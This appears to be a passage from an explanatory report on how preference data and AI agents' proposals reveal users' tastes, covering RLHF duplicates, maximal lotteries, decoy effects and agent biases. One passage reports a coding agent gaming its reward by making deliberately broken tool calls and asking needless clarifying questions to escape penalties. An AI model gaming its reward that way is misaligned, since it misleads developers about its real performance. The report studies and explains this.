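| 10 | 78% |

With two responses, the threshold is 50% for any ζ, so the model always learns what the majority prefers, but with four, a 60% majority is too small. The threshold also rises with ζ, so a model that already writes mostly what people want is more likely to learn the opposite. The proof covers both DPO and training with a separate reward model, but assumes all responses of one kind get the same reward.

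Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting each pick into pairs might help, though they warn that this could have its own flaws. In their three-response example, pairing the picked response with every rejected one doesn't change the result. Out of 100 picks, the majority's 60 each produce one win over the minority's response, while the minority's 40 each produce two wins over the majority's responses. The minority's response wins 80 of these 140 comparisons, which again gives it a lead of ln(4/3). If annotators ranked all three responses, the majority's kind would win 120 of 200 comparisons, or 60%. The failure comes from recording only the winner, because a pick doesn't show that the majority also preferred its second choice to the minority's response.

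Some methods fail even with pairwise questions. *Inclusive learning* trains a language model so that the relative probabilities of two responses match how often people choose each one. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another. If there are ten possible responses of the majority's kind and n of the minority's, the model produces the majority's kind with probability 15/(15 + n), which is 60% when n is 10 but only 13% when n is 100. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, because there are more ways to phrase a long answer than a short one.

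### The experiment with four responses

To test the failure on a real reward model, Xu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer had won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 usually gave a brief no, and GPT-4 usually added some background. The researchers also used GPT-4 to simulate annotators, telling it to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one the other 70%.

One reward model was trained on 800 questions, each with one response from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. Another was trained on 800 questions, each with one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time in both cases. On new pairs of responses, the first reward model predicted the annotators' choice about 70% of the time. The second was right less than half the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's responses higher than GPT-4's.

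This agrees with the theory. When three similar responses split 70% of the choices evenly, each gets about 23%, less than the 30% that goes to the concise one. GPT-4's responses would together have needed more than 75% of the choices for each to be chosen more often than the concise one.

The experiment shows that the failure can affect a neural network, but not how common it is. The researchers chose the three-to-one mix themselves and published results for only one prompt, although they say that others gave similar results. The annotators were also simulated by language models, which have inconsistencies of their own. In *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a model answers a survey question about the importance of family. Removing the option "not at all important", which the model almost never chose, lowered the odds of "very important" over "not very important" from 12:1 to 5:1. The removed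 option wasn't a near-copy of either answer, so a simulated annotator may violate IIA where a person wouldn't.

### Duplicates in pairwise data

Near-copies can also distort rewards when every question shows only two responses. If each pair appears equally often and every response can have its own reward, the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their average win rate against the others. The *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it, produces the same order. A response's position therefore depends on which other responses the developer included.

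*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. With only red and blue available, blue wins by three votes to two. Adding green puts red ahead on average win rate, 70% to 60%, because everyone prefers red to green but only three people prefer blue to green.

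Green comes directly below red in everyone's ranking, so it resembles a slightly worse copy of red. Red is still defensible, since everyone ranked it first or second and two people ranked blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring this kind of broad acceptability. But the developer would get red or blue depending on whether the data happened to include green, which nobody ranked first.

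The result also depends on how developers process the labels. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the labels for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. This ranks options by how many others they beat, so blue would win. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a similar result, that RLHF follows majority preferences between pairs when a single evaluator labels each comparison.

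Procaccia and colleagues propose that adding a near-copy of a response should barely change any reward, and prove that standard reward fitting fails this test. To fix this, they weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. In one illustration, a response has a weight of 0.375, and adding a near-copy brings the pair's combined weight to only 0.42.

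Procaccia and colleagues tested the weighting method on descriptions of Paris, using GPT-4o-mini both to write the descriptions and to simulate annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard fitting gave the highest average reward to descriptions about romance in the original data, but to descriptions about art after they added near-copies. With the weights, the average rewards stayed roughly the same despite the near-copies. The researchers caution that the test doesn't show how often near-copies cause trouble in practice. The method also relies on a measure of distance between texts, so a poor measure could treat a correct answer and a subtly wrong one as copies.

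Reward models can rank two nearly identical responses in the wrong order even when everyone agrees which is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) constructs an example in which rewards are a weighted sum of features and two responses differ very slightly. Training sets the weights to fit larger differences between other responses, and those weights happen to favour the response that everyone likes less.

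### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the single reward with a *maximal lottery*, a voting rule that chooses a probability for each option. Let p be the lottery and q any other set of probabilities. If we draw option i from p and option j from q, p is a maximal lottery when

average of (share who prefer i to j − share who prefer j to i) ≥ 0

for every q. In other words, no other lottery beats it on average.

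If one option beats every other by majority vote, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the colour example, it chooses blue whether or not green is available. If red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, all by the same margin, it chooses each colour with probability one third.

A language model can approximate this rule through *Nash learning from human feedback*, which trains it to produce responses that people prefer to those from other versions of itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons of colours. After RLHF, the model almost always answered blue when the data covered two colours and red when they covered three. After training with a method that approximates maximal lotteries, it answered blue in both cases. When the majority preferences formed a cycle, RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour,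 while the other method produced each colour about a third of the time.

These tests used one-word answers and simulated people with perfectly consistent rankings, so they confirm the theory but show little about ordinary conversation. One weakness of maximal lotteries is that they ignore how strongly people feel, and they give all the probability to an option that beats every other with just 51% of the vote. Halpern and colleagues also note that exact copies of an option don't affect the outcome, but near-copies can, however close they are to the original.

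### Similar routes for a robot

A robot that learns from demonstrations constantly faces this problem, because almost every route has countless near-copies. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested how people choose among similar routes by asking online participants to pick a route around an obstacle. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same left route and three similar routes on the right, and 41% went left, compared with the 23% that the logit rule predicted.

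Bobu and colleagues' alternative, called LESS, divides the weight of each route by a measure of how many similar routes there are:

P(route) is proportional to exp(reward of the route) / (total similarity of all routes to it)

LESS predicted that 47.5% would still go left. The results differed significantly from the logit rule's prediction but not from LESS's. With only 37 people in the second group, though, the experiment can't rule out that the extra routes drew some people to the right.

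The number of near-copies also changes what a robot infers from a demonstration. Suppose the robot starts out thinking a person is equally likely to prefer the left or the right. Her utility is 1 for the side she prefers and 0 for the other, and b is 1. If there is one route on each side, the robot should be 73% sure that she prefers whichever side she chooses. If there are three near-copies on the right and the robot treats them as separate options, it will be only 63% sure that she prefers the right after she takes one of them, but 81% sure that she prefers the left after she goes left. The logit rule therefore makes the robot learn too little from demonstrations with many near-copies and too much from unusual ones.

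Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. The robot couldn't consider every possible route, so it compared each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. In a task where people kept the mug away from a laptop, LESS produced more consistent conclusions from one sample to another when each sample contained up to 100 routes, but this advantage disappeared with 300 or more.

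When the researchers combined all 12 demonstrations, the logit rule gave the more consistent conclusions. The researchers suggest that a few unusual demonstrations dominated the result whichever alternatives the robot sampled. They didn't know people's true preferences, so they couldn't check whether the more consistent conclusions were also correct.

### Decoys

In all the examples so far, a similar option takes choices away from its near-copy or leaves them unchanged, but it can also make people choose the near-copy more often. Suppose the Harbour is quiet and expensive and the Market is noisy and cheap. A booking site adds the Pier, which is slightly noisier and slightly more expensive than the Harbour. Hardly anyone books the Pier, but more people may now book the Harbour because it looks good by comparison. Psychologists call this the *attraction effect*. In the *compromise effect*,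 the site instead adds a hotel that is even quieter and much more expensive, and more people book the Harbour because it is now the middle option.

Neither nested nor mixed logit can explain such an increase. In any random utility model with stable tastes, adding an option can't raise another option's share. This property is called *regularity*, and the same limit applied to the jams in the choice overload study. A learner who sees the Harbour only next to the Pier may overestimate how much people like the Harbour.

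One explanation is that people compare options with one another when they don't yet know what they want. Liu and Trueblood, in *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, tested whether context effects disappear once people have experience with the options. Participants chose between jobs that involved counting shapes on a screen, such as three screens of 16 shapes or two screens of 24. In some rounds they then had to do the job they chose.

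The effects remained after people had tried the jobs, but in the opposite direction. Adding a decoy made people less likely to choose the option it was supposed to help. Liu and Trueblood found this reversal fairly robust, and other recent studies have found reversals too. A learner therefore can't correct for decoys by assuming they always help the option they resemble.

### Testing a record of choices

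A learner can check for these problems by comparing choices made with and without a particular option. Suppose a booking site shows 500 travellers two hotels, the Harbour and the Market, and 365 (73%) book the Harbour. The site then lists the Market's new wing, the Annex, as a separate hotel and shows all three to another 500 travellers. If people like the Annex as much as the Market, the Harbour's share in the second group indicates which model fits.

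| The Harbour's share after the site adds the Annex | Model that fits |
|---|---|
| Falls to about 57% | The ordinary logit rule |
| Stays near 73% | Nested or mixed logit |
| Rises clearly above 73% | No random utility model with stable tastes |

If the Harbour keeps its 365 bookings and the other two split the rest evenly, the odds of booking the Harbour over the Market double from 2.7 to 5.4. That change is about four standard errors, so 500 travellers in each group are enough to detect it.

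Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Austin Benson and others that found that many real datasets violate IIA. But a violation can also appear because the site shows the Annex mainly to people who already like the Market, as in the earlier example of cat people and dog people. The site should therefore choose at random who sees the Annex.

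## What does approving an AI agent's search result reveal?

When a user approves the only result an AI agent presents, she reveals that she prefers approving it to rejecting it. Her approval reveals almost nothing about the options the agent searched but didn't show. The result also depends on how the agent scores and compares options, so a learner that treats it as the user's own choice will mistake some effects of the agent's method for her preferences.

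### One answer after 10,000 hotels

Suppose the traveller wants a weekend away anywhere in Spain or Portugal and asks an AI agent to find a hotel. The agent searches 10,000 hotels and proposes the Harbour, and she accepts. Her answer could only be yes or no, so it provides at most one bit of information about her preferences, however many hotels the agent searched. If she had weighed all 10,000 herself and picked one without noise, her choice could have provided 13.3 bits.

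The candidate pool contains 10,000 hotels, but her choice set contains only the Harbour and the outside option of staying at home. Suppose she prefers staying at home to 60% of the hotels. If she chooses without noise, her acceptance shows that the Harbour is in the top 40% of the pool, which puts it at the 80th percentile on average. Her favourite of all 10,000 would be at the 99.99th. She would have accepted a hotel at the 61st percentile as readily as the best one in the pool.

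One bit is the maximum, and a good agent gets much less, because it can usually predict the answer.

| Chance that she accepts | Bits if she accepts | Bits if she refuses | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 61% | 0.71 | 1.36 | 0.96 |
| 97% | 0.04 | 5.06 | 0.19 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.01 |

The two middle rows match the approval rates for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to run a command but reject 39% of its plans. An answer about a plan can therefore be about five times as informative as an answer about a command. The 0.19 bits for a command may be an overestimate, since Anthropic suspects that many users approve these requests by reflex.

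### One hotel or a varied three

An agent that shows three hotels gives the traveller four possible answers, counting the outside option of staying at home, so her choice can provide up to two bits of information. How much it provides depends on how the hotels differ. Suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to want quiet, nightlife or a low price. The Harbour has a utility of 10 if she wants quiet and 0 otherwise. The Market is the same for nightlife, and the Hostel for a low price. The Airport has a utility of 6 whatever she wants, and staying at home has a utility of 3.

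| What the agent shows | Her average utility | Bits about what she wants |
|---|---|---|
| The Airport | 6.0 | 0 |
| The Harbour | 5.3 | 0.92 |
| The Airport and two near-copies of it | 6.0 | 0 |
| The Harbour, the Market and the Hostel | 10.0 | 1.58 |

If the agent can show only one hotel, it has to choose between serving her well and learning about her. The Airport is the best single proposal, but she always accepts it, so the agent learns nothing. Showing the varied three is best for both purposes, which agrees with the earlier result about sets of hotels in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010). The example shows that this result doesn't carry over to a single proposal that the user can only accept or refuse.

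A varied set of options can also help people find out what they want. *Beyond expert users* (2026) points out that a first-time buyer rarely knows which features will matter to her until she looks at real products. Someone who has never stayed near a nightclub may not think to ask for quiet. If the agent shows her only one hotel, she has less chance to discover that quiet matters to her before she arrives.

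How many options an agent should show depends partly on how much the user has already told it. In *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026) model a user who spends effort both on describing her preferences precisely and on looking through the recommendations. The effort of looking grows with the logarithm of the number of recommendations. If the agent draws each recommendation at random from its beliefs about her favourite product, she often does best to describe some of what she wants and let the agent cover the rest with several options. In their example with 15 relevant features, the best number of recommendations is 15, although the growth rate they give implies nine or ten.

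The answer changes if the agent can adjust how closely its recommendations follow her description. With many features, the best policy then relies entirely on description or entirely on search, whichever takes less effort. An agent that can make only one recommendation should match her description. The model assumes that she always finds the best option shown, but people often failed to do this in the earlier experiments on large sets.

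A shopper can make a mistake even when choosing between two options. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) compare an AI assistant that shows a shopper the two best products for her with an agent that picks one for her to approve. They assume that people who compare products give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out.

For example, suppose the Harbour is worth €200 to the traveller and costs €80, and a booking site shows it next to the Airport, which is worth €60 and costs €30. Quality differs proportionally more than price, so she focuses on quality and books the Harbour, gaining €120. An assistant then replaces the Airport with the Market, which is worth €150 and costs €50, and the Harbour's price falls to €76. Price now differs proportionally more, so she focuses on price. If she gives quality half its proper weight, the Market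 looks better by €1, so she books it and gains only €100. She ends up worse off even though the assistant showed her the two best hotels and the best one had become cheaper.

A learner who saw only that choice would conclude that she prefers the Market. An agent that proposed only the Harbour would have avoided the mistake, but in the model the agent knows exactly how much each shopper will pay for quality. A real agent would have to learn this, and it would learn slowly from approvals of single proposals.

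### Selection on error

An agent can't observe how good a hotel will be for the traveller, so it ranks hotels by an estimated score. Suppose each score is the hotel's true value plus an independent error, and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 scores is about 3.5 on average, and the highest of 10,000 is about 5.4.

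Half of each of those numbers is error. A hotel can get a high score by being good or by being overrated, and since true values and errors vary equally, the two contribute equally on average. In general, the expected true value of a hotel with score s is

s · (variance of true values) / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

| Hotels searched | Average score of the agent's pick | Average true value of the pick | Average true value of the best hotel |
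|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Searching more hotels still helps, since the pick's true value rises from 1.8 to 2.7 as the search grows from 100 hotels to 10,000. But the agent's overestimate grows by the same amount. Halving every score would correct the agent's forecast but leave the ranking unchanged. The agent would pick a different hotel only if it knew that some scores were less reliable than others, for instance because they were based on five reviews instead of 2,000.

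If a few errors are very large, a wider search can make the agent's pick worse. Suppose one hotel in 1,000 has fake reviews that add 10 to its score. A search of 100 hotels has a 10% chance of including one. A search of 10,000 will almost certainly include several, and the agent will pick one of them. The average true value of its pick falls from about 1.6 with 100 hotels to 1.1 with 10,000.

### When approval catches the error

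The traveller can catch the agent's error only if she can see it before she answers. If she reads the same fake reviews as the agent, she will overrate the hotel too, and her approval will provide no independent evidence.

Even if she can judge the hotel perfectly, she will refuse it only if it is worse than her outside option. Suppose the agent picks from 10,000 hotels, none with fake reviews. If staying at home is as good as an average hotel, she will refuse the pick about once in 10,000 times, even though half of its score is error. If she could borrow a friend's flat with a value of 2.5, she would refuse about 38% of the time. Her approval is therefore a good check against terrible picks, but it does little to catch picks that are merely worse than something else the agent found.

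Showing her more hotels makes the check stronger. If the agent shows its three highest-scoring hotels and she judges them accurately, the one she books has a true value of about 3.2 on average, compared with 2.7 when the agent shows only its top pick. That closes about 40% of the gap between the top pick and the best hotel in the pool. The agent also learns which of its scores were too high.

People don't always examine what they approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers approved it 86% of the time. They weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. But if people approve 97% of ordinary commands and 86% of dangerous ones, an approval is very weak evidence that a command is safe.

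People may also fail to notice a poor result afterwards. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees without asking them to approve any deals. In two of four parallel versions of the market, a random half of participants had Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model than the Claude Opus 4.5 used by the rest. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, compared with a median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

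But participants rated the deals as equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in those two versions, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. Someone who sells a bike for $38 doesn't know that another agent would have got $65, so her satisfaction can't reflect the difference.

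### More search results, worse purchases

The calculations so far assume that the agent compares every option it finds. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found that real agents may not. In their simulated market, AI agents shopped for customers and other AI agents represented businesses. The main test of how many search results to give an agent had 300 restaurants and 100 customers, each of whom wanted particular Mexican dishes and amenities, such as outdoor seating.

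An order that met all of a customer's requirements was worth twice the average price of the dishes, and any other order was worth nothing. The researchers measured *consumer welfare*, the total value of the orders minus what the customers paid. They then raised the number of search results from three to 100.

| Shopping agent | Fall in consumer welfare |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 44% |
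| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.4% |

Seeing more search results didn't usually lead models to compare more businesses. Most contacted only a few, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception, but contacting more businesses didn't improve its outcomes.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that two problems combine to cause the fall. With a longer list, agents start more conversations with businesses that don't suit the customer. These conversations fill the agent's *context window* (the text it can take into account at once) and make the first offers to arrive more likely to be poor. The agents also tend to accept early offers. In a separate test, models chose the first proposal 60–100% of the time and almost never chose the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time.

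The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis and note that their market's design may have contributed. When they gave agents the three best-matching businesses directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible welfare, so these models could choose well from a short, relevant list. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 used minimal reasoning, so the exact figures probably don't describe the best agents of late 2026.

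Psychologists' explanations of choice overload in people don't necessarily apply to AI agents, but the consequence for a learner is similar. If an agent receives 100 results and accepts the first offer, it may have considered only one business. The purchase then reveals which business replied first, and the customer's approval reveals only that the order was acceptable.

### What the pick reveals about the agent

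Shopping agents have biases of their own. In randomised experiments for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models a page of eight products in two rows of four and asked them to buy one for a typical person. They shuffled the products' positions and varied their prices, ratings, review counts and badges, then fitted the logit rule to about 3,800–4,000 choices per model. The table shows what their estimates imply for a product that the agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time.

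| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Gaining an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Gaining a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Gaining 0.1 in average rating | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle two. When shown the same eight fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit model 45% of the time, while the other two models bought it about 25% of the time. A user who switched agents could therefore appear to have changed her tastes.

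Suppose a page shows two hotels, one in each row, that are equally good for the traveller, and she would approve either. Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the one in the top row 77% of the time. A learner who treated these bookings as her own choices would wrongly infer that the top hotel's utility is 1.2 higher.

Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced its effect on their picks. Position still mattered when Allouah and colleagues replaced the web page with a plain list of data, so page layout wasn't the only cause. Telling the models to ignore position and prioritise price did make them much more sensitive to price, which suggests that an agent's picks partly reflect the user's request and partly its own defaults.

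A learner could estimate an agent's biases the same way, by shuffling the options, and then subtract them, but it would have to repeat the measurement after every update. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

### What deployed agents learn from users' responses

Some companies already train agents on how users respond to them. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its Tab model on whether programmers accepted the model's suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, programmers accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model seems to have improved mainly by leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected.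 This saves users time, but their responses also provide less information about unusual suggestions.

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learns from richer signals. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor collects users' responses, converts them into rewards and releases an updated model as often as every five hours. In a comparison between versions, the updated agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. An edit that a programmer keeps is probably better evidence than one she only accepts, because she has had time to run the code and find its faults. The researchers still found the signal noisy and needed large batches of data to make progress.

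Composer also learned to avoid bad feedback without doing better work. Agents use tools to read files and run commands. The researchers at first discarded examples in which the agent called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and those failures never counted against it. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The researchers fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures and the second by changing the reward.

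A hotel agent could do the same. If its developer rewards it for acceptances and ignores searches that end without a proposal, the agent can raise its score by proposing only when acceptance is nearly certain. The developer should therefore record every search, including those that led to no proposal.

Finished work can also omit useful information. To predict programmers' next edits, GitHub first trained a model on pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers submit for review. The model too often suggested nothing. GitHub concluded that it needed records of live editing, because pull requests don't show how the code looked while programmers were still working on it.

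Feedback may become rarer as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect users to respond once every few hours or less often, though each response will be clearer because it will concern a complete result. Even a clear yes or no provides at most one bit of information, so an agent that works for hours before asking for approval may also need to ask about parts of the result.

### Why a pass or a fail can mislead a whole market

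One user's approval or refusal can also affect what agents propose to other users. In *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) model customers who arrive one after another and learn from the record that earlier customers left. Each customer can pay to check whether a firm meets her needs before buying. If a firm's record becomes bad enough, customers stop checking the firm, so its record can never recover.

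Cheaper search always helps in this model if prices and the depth of the checks stay the same. Customers keep checking firms they would otherwise have abandoned after a few unlucky failures, so the market learns about at least as many firms. But the market can learn less when a search reveals more before the purchase.

Suppose customers are looking for a caterer. A successful event is worth 1, the price is 0 and a check costs 0.2. It is worth checking a caterer only if

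V·Q − P − c/π > 0

where V is the value of a successful event, Q is the chance that a caterer who passes the check will turn out well, P is the price, c is the cost of the check, and π is the estimated chance of passing.

At first, customers' agents check only whether the caterer is free on the right date. This caterer is free for 99% of customers, but the market initially thinks the figure is equally likely to be 99% or 1%. The caterer can also meet the guests' dietary needs two thirds of the time, and when it can, the food is good three quarters of the time. Q is therefore 1/2, and the caterer is worth checking as long as π is above 0.4. If the first check fails, which has a 1% chance of happening, agents will stop checking this caterer. Overall, the market has a 98/99 chance of learning that the caterer is usually free.

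Better agents then check dietary needs too, for the same total cost. Q rises to 3/4, so the checks are worthwhile as long as π is above 0.27. But the caterer now fails 34% of its checks, and the platform records only that it failed. After one failure at the start, the market's estimate of the chance that the caterer is usually free is 25.5%. The estimated chance of passing falls to 0.17, which is below 0.27, so nobody checks the caterer again.

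| What agents check | What the platform records | Chance that the market learns the caterer is usually free |
|---|---|---|
| The date | Pass or fail | 99% |
| The date and dietary needs | Pass or fail overall | At most 66% |
| The date and dietary needs | The result of each check | 99% |

Recording each check solves the problem. The market already knows how often the caterer can meet dietary needs, so a failure on that check doesn't change its estimate of how often the caterer is free. Lucier and colleagues prove that, with this kind of record and a single cost for the whole inspection, more informative search never reduces what the market learns in the long run.

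They also simulated a market with 15 firms, five checks and 5,000 customers. When agents could make all five checks before buying, an average of 13.3 firms were still in use at the end if the platform recorded each check, and 6.7 if it recorded only the overall result. Estimated customer utility was 0.92 and 0.76, respectively. In the main simulation, more checks still made customers better off under both kinds of record, so losing useful firms reduced the benefit of better search but didn't eliminate it.

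The guarantee assumes fixed prices and truthful reports. If firms can change their prices, more informative search can make customers worse off, even when the platform records every check. It leaves each customer with fewer suitable firms, so those firms face less competition and can charge more.

### What an agent should record

When a traveller refuses a hotel, the refusal alone doesn't show whether she objected to the price, the noise or the date. An agent that records only the refusal may wrongly lower its estimate of how well each of these suits her. If it asks for her reason, it can update only the relevant estimate. The agent should also keep the results of its own checks, since a hotel that was full one weekend may be ideal on another.

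Platforms can share this information without releasing whole conversations. In Lucier and colleagues' model, the market can learn from just the number of passes and failures on each check, though they warn that even these totals could reveal sensitive information.

To correct for its own biases, an agent also needs to record which hotels it compared, their order, the score it gave each one and which ones it showed the traveller. After the stay, it can ask her to rate the hotel and compare her rating with its score. If hotels with scores near 5.4 repeatedly turn out to be worth 2.7, the agent will learn that half of a high score is error, which it could not learn from her approvals alone.

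An agent that always proposes its highest-scoring hotel will rarely discover that it has underrated another. It can reduce this problem by sometimes proposing a different hotel at random and recording the probability of doing so, which lets a learner weight the responses correctly. In the example with 10,000 hotels, if the agent proposes the top hotel 80% of the time and the second and third 10% each, the average true value of its proposals falls only from about 2.72 to 2.68.
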